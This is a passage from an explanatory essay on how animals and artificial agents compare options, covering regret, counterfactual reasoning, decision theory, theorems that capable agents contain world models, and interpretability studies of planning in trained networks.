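P(x) is the chance that x comes to mind, p(x) is how common it is, and V(x) is how good it is. The smaller τ is, the more the value matters. Suppose a person eats pasta on 50% of evenings, curry on 30% and instant noodles on 20%, and values them at 1, 2 and 0. With τ at 1, curry comes to mind first 59% of the time, pasta 36% and noodles 5%, even though she eats pasta more often than curry.

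Such a filter saves much effort, because nobody could predict the results of everything they might do. In *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value Representation*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) suggest how it could work. In nine experiments with nearly 4,000 people, options tended to come to mind if they had been valuable in the past, even when that value was irrelevant to the present problem. People then chose among them by working out which suited the problem best. In the terms of earlier sections, people used cached values to generate options and a model to help select one.

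The drawback is that a person may never think of an option that was usually bad but would be excellent now. It is unclear how much of this is new in humans. A rat's cached values could limit which paths it considers in the same way, and nobody has shown that they don't. Filtering by moral norms is more likely to be a human addition, because it requires having such norms.

### When children begin to feel regret

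People also evaluate the options they rejected, but children take years to do this the way adults do. In *Do Children Who Experience Regret Make Better Decisions?*, O'Connor, McCormack and Feeney (2014) let children choose between two boxes and then showed them a better prize in the other one. They counted children as experiencing regret if they felt worse about their own prize after seeing the alternative. Both regret and a tendency to choose the better box when offered the boxes again appeared at about age seven.

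Six- and seven-year-olds who had shown regret were more likely to choose well the next time, even after the researchers accounted for age and verbal ability. Differences in memory didn't explain the result. McCormack, O'Connor and colleagues (2019) found in *Experiencing Regret about a Choice Helps Children Learn to Delay Gratification* that children who regretted taking a quick prize were more likely to wait for a better one when they faced the choice again.

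The age at which regret begins is less certain than these results suggest. In *When the Alternative Would Have Been Better*, Rafetseder and Perner (2012) found that asking young children twice how happy they were could make them change their answer for reasons other than regret. After correcting for this, Rafetseder and Perner found no clear regret before age nine.

It is also hard to show that regret causes children to choose better the second time. As with the monkeys that saw the juice they had missed, raising their estimate of the other option's value would be enough to improve their next choice, and the same attention to the missed prize might also produce the regret. To test whether regret itself has an effect, researchers would have to change how much children regret a choice without changing what they know about the other box, then see whether their next choice changes.

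## How can it help to consider actions that will never be taken?

A rat at a fork in a maze may work out what lies down both arms, but it will enter only one. Suppose its brain and the maze follow fixed physical laws, and their present state means that it can only turn left. Before turning, the rat may still work out what would happen if it turned right.

Anna Salamon, who named the could/would/should algorithm, presented this as a puzzle in 2009. People, some other animals and many computer programs use roughly this algorithm to choose, which suggests that comparing options is useful. But each of these systems is a physical process that does one thing. Asking what would happen if it did something else seems to mean asking about the consequences of something impossible, and it isn't clear why the answer should help an animal find food.

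One reader doubted that the procedure has arisen independently many times. Perhaps it evolved only once, and people later copied it into their programs. That would weaken the evidence that it is especially useful, but its single origin would still need an explanation.

### Why open futures don't explain it

A deterministic system has only one future. If the rat is such a system, only one of the two turns is really open to it, so thinking can't help by letting it pick the better of two open turns. Saying that both turns are open doesn't explain much even if physics leaves some things to chance.

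Suppose the left arm holds 3 pellets and the right arm 2. If the rat's estimates of what each arm holds determine which way it turns, it gets 3 pellets, and it would do just as well if earlier events had determined those estimates. If both turns instead stayed open and equally likely until the last moment, whatever the rat had worked out, it would get 2.5 pellets on average. Having both turns open also wouldn't help the rat learn what the right arm contains.

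In the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) imagined a computer program that simulates a whole world, including a creature with fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. The program fixes everything that will happen there. The creature works out that one step would get it the fruit and the other would take it over the edge, so it steps towards the fruit. Its reasoning about the cliff helps keep it from falling. A creature that decided that thinking was pointless because the future was already fixed would do worse.

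This explains why thinking isn't futile in a deterministic world. A calculator still has to add two numbers even though their sum is already determined. But this doesn't explain what the creature's estimate about the cliff is an estimate of.

### Open as far as the rat knows

Perhaps the right turn is impossible only from the point of view of someone who knows everything about the rat. The rat doesn't yet know which way it will turn, so nothing it knows rules out turning right.

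*Possibility and Could-ness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) develops this idea with a simple planning program. The program starts from its present state and labels each state it can find a way to reach as "reachable". It treats its own basic actions as reachable from the start, then works out what they lead to. If it can throw a rock, and a thrown rock breaks the window, then it can break the window. On this account, "could" is a label the planner uses during its search, and the label can apply even if physics allows only one outcome. The planner can't identify which of the candidate actions it will output until it has finished the search.

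If the rat simply predicted its own turn and then acted on the prediction, a prediction of either "left" or "right" would come true, so accuracy couldn't be used to determine which turn is better. Even a perfect predictor couldn't always help by announcing the choice in advance. Ismael points out in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that someone could build a device that does the opposite of any prediction it receives. Even if fixed laws determined everything the device did, no prediction announced to it would be correct. Rats presumably don't behave this way, but the device shows that a future can be fixed even if nobody can correctly tell the chooser what it will be.

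An option has to depend on what the agent believes and wants, though, and not just be something the agent is unsure will happen. *Possibility and Could-ness* contrasts "I could have a heart attack at any time" with "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to". The first may be true of someone for whom the second is false. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz, 2020) compares a hiker at a junction with someone who has fallen out of a helicopter. Both may be unsure exactly where they will end up, but the hiker's turn depends on what she believes and wants, while the other person will hit the ground whatever he believes or wants. By the same test, if the rat would turn right after coming to dislike banana, then turning right is an option today, even though it likes banana and will turn left.

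Schwarz adds that an option shouldn't include anything the chooser is unsure of. Suppose you find a berry that is 60% likely to be a blueberry, worth 1 to you, and 40% likely to be a poisonous tutsan berry, worth −10. The option "eat this berry" is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4. Listing it as "eat a blueberry" might describe the act correctly, but it assumes something you don't know. The option would then be worth 1, and you would poison yourself 40% of the time.

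We have a reasonable account of "could" that is compatible with determinism, but it doesn't yet tell us how to work out what would happen if the rat turned right. One method is to look at the probability of each outcome given that the rat turns right. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) shows why this can fail. If a good enough description of the world gives the right turn a probability of zero, the calculation divides by zero. Adding a little uncertainty avoids that problem but creates another. Suppose an agent almost never takes the best action, and when it does, it is usually because a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits. Given that it takes the best action, its circuits are probably damaged, so the action may seem not worth taking.

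### The same parts in another arrangement

Another reader of Salamon's outline thought the puzzle was less deep than it looked, because possible situations consist of the same kinds of things as actual ones and follow the same rules. A brain that can represent "the rat is in the left arm" already has what it needs to represent "the rat is in the right arm". Nothing in the second representation marks it as unreal, and it will be true on another day, when the rat is in the right arm.

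This explains well how a rat can represent an untaken turn without special machinery, but not why the representation should be accurate. The same parts can also form "The right arm holds a hundred pellets", whether or not it does. Logic alone doesn't help, because if the rat adds "I turn right" to beliefs that include "I turn left", it has a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that the right arm holds a hundred pellets. The rat needs a rule for which beliefs to leave out when it supposes that it turns right.

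### Setting the turn

The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out such a rule. In *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects* (2013), he writes do(x) for setting a variable X to a fixed value x. In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. To see what do(x) changes, you remove every arrow that points into X, give X the value x, and follow the remaining arrows.

Suppose the maze is warm on half of all days and cold on the other half. In the cold, each feeder jams and drops two pellets fewer than usual:

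| | Left arm | Right arm |
|---|---|---|
| Warm day | 3 pellets | 2 pellets |
| Cold day | 1 pellet | 0 pellets |

There is a heater near the left arm. While the rat is still getting to know the maze, it goes left on nine cold days out of ten and right on nine warm days out of ten. The diagram has three variables (the temperature T, the turn A and the number of pellets R) and three arrows:

T → A, T → R, A → R

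Over 100 days, the rat goes left 45 times in the cold and 5 times in the warm, and gets 45 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 60 pellets, or 1.2 per visit. It goes right 5 times in the cold and 45 times in the warm, and gets 5 × 0 + 45 × 2 = 90 pellets, or 1.8 per visit. The left arm holds one pellet more than the right every day. Its average is lower only because the rat mostly went there in the cold, but a rat that chose by these averages would turn right.

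To find out what turning left would bring, we remove the arrow from temperature to turn and weight each kind of day by how common it is:

E[R | do(a)] = Σ P(t) × r(a,t)

Here E[R | do(a)] is the average number of pellets the rat would get if something set its turn to a, P(t) is the probability of temperature t, and r(a,t) is the number of pellets the table lists for turn a at temperature t. Turning left gives an average of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 pellets, and turning right gives 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, so the rat should turn left.

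One morning, the rat notices that it is warm, compares the three pellets it expects on the left with the two it expects on the right, and turns left. If the experimenter lifts the lid of the right-hand feeder, there will be two pellets in it, as the rat's model predicts. The rat learned this number on warm days when it turned right, and the number still applies today because the feeder works the same way whichever way the rat goes.

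The rat's turn still has causes after the arrow is removed, so the laws of physics don't have to fail. The model leaves those causes out because the number of pellets in each arm doesn't depend on why the rat went there. If that independence holds, the claim about what the rat would find is true. The rule doesn't depend on free will either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably independent causal process that need not involve human action, so a door that swung shut across the left arm for some unrelated reason would count as one.

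The experimenter could also test the claim by shutting that door on other warm mornings and counting the pellets. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, likewise treats statements about interventions as testable, and draws a parallel with machines that use the effects of actions they have tried to learn the effects of actions they haven't.

A rat with only cached values might also learn that the left arm is better, but more slowly. If it ignored the temperature, its scores would start near 1.2 for left and 1.8 for right, so it would begin by turning right every day. The right arm would then give only 1 pellet on average. Once its score dropped below 1.2, the rat would switch to the left arm and find that it gives 2. By choosing according to its scores instead of the temperature, the rat would have removed the arrow from temperature to choice in the maze itself. A causal model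 lets the rat skip the poor visits to the right arm.

Regret requires a further step, which is to infer what another action would have brought on a particular occasion, given what happened. Suppose the rat can't sense the temperature, turns left and finds one pellet. It could infer that the day is cold and that it would therefore have found nothing on the right, even though a right turn brings one pellet on average. On his blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2019), Pearl distinguishes questions about what would have happened from questions about interventions, and notes that some of the former can't be expressed in terms of do(x). A rat choosing a turn only needs to answer a question about interventions, so success at choosing is no evidence that it can work out what the other turn would have brought.

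### What selection rewards

The causal model explains how an estimate about a turn the animal never takes can be true. Natural selection can explain why animals came to use such estimates, because it acts on the results that a way of choosing produces over many occasions.

Suppose a smell at the entrance shows which arm of a maze holds three pellets and which holds two, and each arm is the better one half the time. Rats that always turn left average 2.5 pellets, while rats that compare the arms correctly average 3. A rat gets no food that day from estimating the arm it rejects, but it can't know which estimate it could have skipped until it has compared them, and it will enter the rejected arm on other days.

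The estimates needn't be perfect. If the rats rank the arms correctly 80% of the time, they average 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8 pellets. That is 0.3 more than they would get without comparing, so comparing is worthwhile if the time and energy it takes are worth less than that. Even estimates that are far off can work if they rank the arms correctly. A rat that expects six pellets and five, instead of three and two, makes the same choices as one that expects the right numbers. Selection therefore gives us reason to expect estimates that lead to good choices, but accurate ones only where errors would make the ranking worse.

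This explanation relies on a claim about something that didn't happen, since it says that rats that compare actions do better than they would have done without comparing. The objection that this is circular has some force, because any claim about what caused the rats' success involves a "would". But selection took place among animals that existed. Some compared actions and some did not, and those that did left more descendants. The procedure could spread without any rat understanding why it helped, and without access to events that never happened.

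### When others predict the choice

The estimates should go wrong when the rest of the world changes with the chooser's action. A mild case is the computer that played rock-paper-scissors against monkeys and exploited patterns in their choices. A monkey might correctly learn that paper had been winning, but if it then chose paper more often, the computer would adjust and past rounds would no longer be a good guide. Some randomness does help here, since an opponent can't exploit a choice it can't predict.

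Newcomb's problem is harder. Drescher describes two boxes, a transparent one with $1,000 in it and an opaque one with either $1 million or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both. A very accurate predictor of people's choices has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if they predicted you would take only that box. If you treat your choice as an intervention, the contents stay fixed, so taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more. But if the predictor is right 90% of the time, people who take only the opaque box average $900,000, while those who take both average 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000.

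Defenders of taking both boxes say that the game rewards people for being irrational, like an exam that gives marks for wrong answers. Drescher replies that you know the rules before you choose and can take them into account. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational, but by the standard of the last section there is little doubt that it is taking one box. If animals often met such predictors, selection would favour those that took one box, because selection acts on ways of choosing and the predictor responds to them.

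The same problem can arise without a predictor. Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical deterministic agents that must each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose an agent evaluates its options by intervening on its own action, and p is the chance that the other agent cooperates. It expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. The other agent reasons the same way, and both get 1. The calculation held the other agent's action fixed while varying the agent's own, although the two actions can't differ.

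Going back to treating actions as evidence would be a mistake. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, a trading program assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would lose it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict what the program will do sends it a message asking for $100 million. She sends the message only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. Once the message arrives, paying is a sign that there is no scandal, so a program that goes by the evidence pays, even though paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. It loses about $100.2 million on average, almost all of it to the researcher, while a program that always refuses loses an average of $0.6 million.

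A newer proposal, functional decision theory, has the agent ask what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Its proponents claim that it does better than both older methods. But Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that the theory requires an account of what would follow if something impossible were true, and that its proponents admit they don't have a satisfactory one. If a procedure's output is a mathematical fact, supposing that it gave another output is like supposing that 7 + 5 equals 13. This is a form of Salamon's puzzle that causal models don't solve.

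The method also has trouble when thinking itself has effects. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent that might overheat if it computes too much. A diagram with a single variable for the agent's action leaves out the heat. Neither problem matters much for a rat at a fork when the food stays where it is.

### Does a pebble compare its options?

Silas Barta, who had objected that a planet would count as a could/would/should agent, later made the same point about a pebble. Somebody who knows the laws of physics can work out everything the pebble might do under different conditions. We could then say that the pebble gives a score of zero to everything except obeying those laws, and obeys them. Physicists also describe a planet's orbit by comparing it mathematically with slightly different paths. If that is enough to count as comparing options, then everything compares options, and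 there is no longer a question of why only some systems do.

But the physicist compares the paths, and nothing in the planet represents an orbit it doesn't follow. If a rat has a world model, some state of its brain represents what lies to the right, and an experimenter can change that state without touching the maze. If the rat is made ill on banana pellets in its cage, it turns right at a fork that hasn't changed. To make a pebble roll the other way, you have to push it, reshape it or tilt the slope.

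The rat can also be wrong. If someone empties the left feeder overnight, the rat still turns left, because it acts on its estimate of the food there. A pebble rolling downhill can't make this kind of mistake. Someone could invent a code that translates the motion of the pebble's atoms into a list of options and payoffs, but the code would have to do all the comparing, and it would have to grow with each new case.

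Barta gave a better example, a chess program that plays its moves straight from a table. Somebody had to find those moves, perhaps by a long search, so the table contains the results of earlier comparisons. But if the table's author changes their mind about a position after finishing the table, the program still plays the same move, so only the search seems to have compared options.

This test doesn't give a sharp boundary. A game-playing program might look up its first six moves and search for the rest, and a rat might predict where one arm of a maze leads while relying on a stored value for the other.

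## Must a capable artificial agent work this way?

Salamon examined the usefulness of comparing options by imagining that you are designing an agent, Joe, to win things for you. If you knew nothing about Joe's world, your best design might be a bundle of wires that happened to have good physical effects and didn't resemble an agent.

She then assumed that Joe's wiring affects the world only through his actions and perhaps through the actions he would have taken in other circumstances. You can then put any computation inside Joe without penalty. If you can work out what Joe should do in a situation, you can build the same reasoning into him and let its result trigger the action. Joe then compares his options because you would have compared them when choosing for him.

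So far this shows only that comparing options does Joe no harm. With unlimited time, you could work out the best response to every situation in advance, and Joe would do just as well by following that list. Salamon concluded that comparing options helps only when computation is limited. For example, a chess program that calculates during the game can spend all its computation on the position that follows its opponent's latest move.

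The argument fails if computing has important effects of its own. In Salamon's example, if the heat from Joe's circuits mattered as much as his actions, you might do better to build something that doesn't compare options. She thought this could happen in a far future with computation packed close to its physical limits.

Salamon also asked how evolution produced humans as rough versions of such agents, but left the question open. Her argument doesn't apply directly to evolution, because natural selection has no reasoning to copy into an animal.

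### How long is the full list?

Suppose a robot detects 40 cues, each either present or absent. A complete list of responses needs an entry for every combination, or 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 × 10¹²) entries. At one byte each, they would fit on a large disk, but working them out at one second per entry would take nearly 35,000 years. If the robot encounters a million situations while in use, it will use at most about one entry in a million. If it instead works out a response in each situation as it arises, at one second each, the total will be less than 12 days.

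Each extra cue doubles the list, so 60 cues need about 10¹⁸ entries. A camera image of 64 by 64 pixels, each either black or white, has about 10¹²³³ possible versions.

Instead of using a full list or making a fresh comparison, an agent can follow rules that each cover many situations. The rule "if the door is open, go through it" covers half of all the combinations of 40 cues. A neural network can learn many such regularities and respond sensibly to situations it has never met, without listing any options. Grouping situations this way shortens the list, much as Schulz's ape shortened its list by grouping cues. Salamon's argument explains why a complete list is a bad design, but not why a compressed one would be. To compare a compressed policy with an agent that predicts outcomes, we need to know what information the policy must contain.

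### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, gave an answer that people still quote as a slogan. Their regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances. Imagine a heater in a greenhouse. The weather and the heater's setting together determine the temperature, and the heater succeeds if it makes the entropy of the temperature as low as possible:

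H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is how often temperature z occurs. Three equally common temperatures give an entropy of about 1.58 bits, and a constant temperature gives zero.

If the heater sometimes uses two settings in the same weather and they produce different temperatures, it could lower the entropy by using one of them more often. The best regulator therefore never mixes such settings. It may still alternate between settings that produce the same temperature, but it would do just as well with only one of them. So the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same weather in the same way. Conant and Ashby called this link from weather to setting a model of the weather.

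This is a very weak kind of model. It doesn't predict what the weather will do or what another setting would bring, and a set of reflexes would qualify. If a cellar stays at one temperature all year without heating, its simplest good regulator leaves the heater off, so the "model" is a single instruction. The measure of success is also odd, since a greenhouse that stayed at a steady 60°C would score perfectly even though its plants died. Conant and Ashby accepted that other regulators could do equally well without being models, but considered them needlessly complex. They also concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently. If "model" means something that predicts, this conclusion goes far beyond what they proved.

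Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove that an observer can still interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The result applies even to a heater, but being able to interpret a heater this way doesn't show that anything inside it represents an alternative action.

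### Finding a model by changing the world

More recent theorems assume that an agent is competent and deduce what it must have learned. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that keeps doing well when someone changes its surroundings. They measure its performance by regret, here the gap between its average payoff and the best possible average payoff.

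Suppose a machine chooses between two feeders, only one of which holds a pellet. We want to know p, the probability that the pellet is on the left. We tell the machine that we will move the pellet to the right with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The chance of finding it on the left is then (1 − q)p. A machine with no regret chooses left while that chance is above 1/2 and right when it is below. If the machine switches when q reaches 0.375, p must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

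The same method can uncover causes. Suppose a light usually shines beside the feeder that holds the pellet, either because the pellet triggers the light or because the light triggers the feeder. If we tell the machine that we have switched on a light by hand, it should follow the light only in the second case. Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments that meet their assumptions, the choices of an agent with no regret are enough to recover the full network of causes that affect the payoff. If the agent has a little regret, errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to that regret, and the method may miss weak causal links.

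The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. To make good decisions there without experimenting on patients, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the best policy must depend on the environment, since otherwise the agent has nothing to learn. Second, the agent's decision must leave the environment unchanged. Choosing a feeder doesn't move the pellet, but a rat that walks down a corridor changes what it can reach next, so the theorem doesn't cover that case. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove the second assumption. The agent must also cope with a very large set of changes, and one that copes with fewer may need to know less.

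### Reading predictions from a policy

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that do change their surroundings. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. The agent receives a goal, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and chooses each action without randomising.

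A goal's depth is the number of steps it specifies, and the failure rate δ limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible policy. If that policy achieves a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time. The agent must meet this standard for all goals up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small subset of them.

Richens and colleagues recover what the agent has learned by giving it either-or goals. Suppose a gate opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it, and the robot must push it ten times. The robot succeeds if its first move is left and the gate opens at most r times, or if its first move is right and the gate opens more than r times. When r is 6, the gate has a 65% chance of opening more than six times, so a perfect robot starts by going right. When r is 7, the gate has a 62% chance of opening at most seven times, so the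 robot goes left. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7 for the probability that the gate opens.

A less competent robot gives a blurrier answer. With a failure rate of 0.5, it can choose the worse side whenever that side is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. Its switch could then come at 6, 7 or 8. Longer goals make the estimate more precise, and in general the error is at most:

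√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

P is the true probability that the action leads to the state in question. For the gate, with δ at 0.25, the error is at most about 0.11 if n is 51 and 0.011 if n is 5,001. Even an agent that often fails must have learned accurate probabilities if it meets the standard on long enough goals.

Rare events are an important exception. If the gate traps the robot on one push in a hundred, the error when n is 51 could be as large as 0.023, more than twice the true probability. The robot could therefore meet the standard without learning that the danger exists.

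Richens and colleagues also tried a version of their method on agents in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's standard. Even so, the average error in the recovered model was low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that agents don't have to be competent at every goal for the result to hold, at least in a small world.

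### Why short-sighted agents are exempt

Now suppose the robot only has goals that it must achieve with its next action. It needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely each one is to work. It would choose the same gate whether the two gates' chances of opening were 90% and 10% or 51% and 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for such immediate goals, no method can recover useful limits on the probabilities from its policy.

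The range of goals matters as well as their length. A rat with cached values for food can follow a long route to a feeder, but those values predict only how much food to expect. The rat could have the best possible policy for food without having learned where water is. Richens and colleagues likewise note that recovering the environment's full dynamics requires the agent's policies for several goals. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a world model saved space only once the rat had several needs.

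### Must the agent consult its model?

Suppose an engineer builds a robot that searches through its options before every move. The engineer then records its response to every combination of goal and history in an enormous table. The table gives the same responses as the robot, so testing either one with the either-or goals recovers the same world model. The table contains enough information to predict the outcomes of actions it doesn't take, but it only looks up responses, like the chess program that plays from a table.

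Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. The model they recover describes the real environment and may differ from whatever the agent uses to choose. The theorem therefore shows only that the information needed to predict outcomes is present in the policy. It doesn't show that the agent lists options, and because the goals come from outside, it doesn't explain where evaluations come from.

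Limited memory makes the table impractical. A network that has to reach thousands of goals in the same building would save a lot of memory by storing the layout once and reusing it. That makes an internal model more likely, but training could still build the results of many comparisons into the network's responses, so that it would have nothing left to compare when it chooses. Finding out which has happened requires evidence from inside trained networks.

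The term "world model" can hide this difference. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for a range of systems, from learned simulators to systems that predict observations and actions together. A system that predicts both together might have no separate part that it consults before acting.

### Randomness and uneven competence

The 2025 proof left open whether an agent could avoid learning about its world by acting at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that it can't if its failure rate is below 1/2. At 1/2, the agent could toss a coin for its first move on every either-or goal, and its choices would reveal nothing about its world.

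Cifuentes also found simpler goals that work. The original goal for ten pushes covers 1,024 possible sequences of openings and failures, but two sequences are enough. We can ask a perfect robot to choose between making the gate open several times in a row and having it fail once. If the probability p that a push opens the gate is 0.7, the robot will choose three openings (probability 0.343) over one failure (0.3), but one failure over four openings (0.24). From these two choices, we can infer that p is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

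The extension to worlds the agent can only partly observe is less convincing. Cifuentes defines the goals by the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. In the proof, the best policy is to choose the right first move and then wander at random until the required events have happened. This works because there is no deadline. Cifuentes warns that the result might be false if agents also had to be quick, as animals and most robots do.

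*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement to do well on every goal with one to do well on average. The proof treats each goal as a bet. If one side wins with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2, always choosing the less likely side loses 75% of the achievable success. An agent that loses only 7.5% can therefore choose that side at most 10% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, always choosing the less likely side loses only about 4%, so an agent can do nearly as well without learning which side is better. Nayebi also notes that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states "that are never tested by the goals".

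Nayebi also shows that an agent with a perfect model of what its actions lead to still can't generally tell what another action would have brought on a particular occasion. Suppose two feeders are each full half the time, and each day is independent of the last. In one world the feeders are always both full or both empty, and in another exactly one is full each day. A robot that can open only one feeder a day finds food half the time in either world, whichever feeder it opens. But if it finds the left feeder empty, the right one would also have been empty in the first world and full in the second. This supports the earlier point that an agent's success at choosing is no evidence that it has the knowledge regret requires.

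Real agents are also better at some things than others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that observing such an agent's policy isn't enough to identify every step of its environment's dynamics. It argues that general agents are typically close to optimal only at the steps critical for their decisions, and limits its guarantees to those steps. We should therefore expect a capable agent's world model to be detailed where its tasks demand it and possibly wrong elsewhere.

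### Which evolutionary pressures carry over?

Changing goals are the clearest pressure that animals and artificial agents share. A rat needs food at one time and water at another, and a general-purpose assistant may receive a different task every few minutes. The theorems apply most directly to both when their goals vary and take many steps to reach.

The danger of making mistakes puts only some of the same pressure on artificial agents as on animals. Richens and colleagues suggest that if a risk of death kept animals from making repeated attempts, either-or navigation tasks could explain world models without social life or uncertain food. This is possible, but an inherited reflex can deal with a danger that ancestors met often, and the theorem by Richens and colleagues doesn't show that natural selection could produce the agent it describes. Engineers can train a simulated robot to avoid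 edges by letting it fall off a cliff a million times. But when the robot meets a danger that the simulation left out, it again can't safely learn by repeated attempts.

In the earlier theorems, the agent knows its task. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) examines what an agent's memory must hold when it has to infer its situation from experience. Suppose one robot saw someone put a key in the left drawer, another saw the key go in the right drawer, and both now face the same closed drawers. For both to fetch the key, their memories must differ. Nayebi's results put limits on how often a successful agent can confuse such histories.

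Energy constrains machines less than it constrains animals. Engineers pay for electricity, but they can run a computer that uses far more power than an animal could get from food. That makes large stored policies more practical, but it also makes looking ahead faster. The five-step search that would take a rat 128 seconds would take a program about a thousandth of a second if it checked a million sequences a second.

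Inherited circuits also matter less for artificial agents than for animals, because engineers can build a planner without an animal's older reactions to danger. Engineers lose some of this freedom when they build on an existing network, which already has learned responses.

The largest difference may be in experience, since an animal has one lifetime to learn in, while engineers can train an agent for as long as they can afford and copy the result. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) gave three agents 1.5 million steps each to learn when to leave a patch of food. The reward shrank the longer an agent stayed, with the nth step in a patch yielding 30 × e^(−0.01n). The best time to leave is when the reward falls to the average the agent can earn per step overall, counting travel time. By this rule, the agent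 should leave after about 86 steps if the next patch is 50 steps away, and after about 115 if it is 100 steps away.

Fonseca and colleagues report that an agent with a learned world model, DreamerV2, came close to the best times for leaving a patch and behaved more like real animals than two model-free agents did. They conclude that anticipation, not reward alone, produces efficient foraging. But the agents differed in their networks and learning methods, and each learning curve came from only three training runs. Each patch also darkened as its reward fell, so a model-free agent could in principle learn how dark a patch should get before leaving it, given the distance to the next one.

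DreamerV2 also normally generates imagined sequences during training. It uses these sequences, here 15 steps long, to adjust its policy, and then acts on that policy without a new search. Its success therefore suggests that a world model can help an agent learn, but not that the agent has to compare its options each time it acts. To separate the benefit for learning from any benefit of comparing options before acting, researchers could test the same network with no world model, with one used only in training, and with one also used before each move. They could then change the distance between patches without retraining the network.

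## What has been found inside trained AI systems, and what does it show?

Researchers have to look inside a trained network to find out whether it compares its options each time it acts. A network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it then turns into an action. Neuroscientists record at most a small share of a rat's brain cells, but researchers can read every activation in a network and change any of them.

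### Reading a plan and changing it

A probe is a simple statistical model that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations, such as which way it will turn later. It gives each direction k a score:

score(k) = wₖ · g

In this formula, g is the list of activations and wₖ is the list of weights the probe learned for direction k. The dot means we multiply the matching entries and add the results. Suppose g is (2, 1), the weights for left are (1, 0) and the weights for right are (−1, 2). Left scores 2 and right scores 0, so the probe predicts a left turn.

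A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about what the network will do, but the network may not use that information. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes the same word. A probe could predict that model's future output perfectly, even though the model plans nothing.

We can test whether the network uses the information by changing its activations. If we add the weights for right to the activations, g becomes (1, 3), so left now scores 1 and right scores 5. If the network then turns right, we have evidence that this representation helps cause its turns. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes representations that are merely compatible with planning from sites that causally affect the output.

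Decoding a rat's theta sweeps is a form of probing. Interfering with the medial septum is a crude intervention because it can't replace one planned route with another.

### A puzzle-solver that learned to plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play by model-free training, without being given a world model. It trained for 250 million moves on boards with four boxes.

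Researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes did much better with the network's activations than with the board alone, so the network had already computed much of what it was going to do. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the plans they decoded became more accurate.

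Bush and colleagues then designed 25 levels with a short route and a long one, and rotated and reflected them to make 200. They added the activations for "never step here" along the short route, and those for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The player took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer of the network they changed. A similar intervention on a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of levels. Random changes of similar size worked in about 30% of levels for the player's route and 4% to 32% for the box's.

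This is strong evidence that the represented route guides the network's moves. The evidence that the network evaluates routes is weaker because it consists mainly of examples. In one, the decoded plan began with a shorter route that was impossible, then changed to a longer one that worked.

### Two routes and a race

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how a similar network builds its plans. Some activations represent pushing a box in a particular direction from a particular square. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can replace it.

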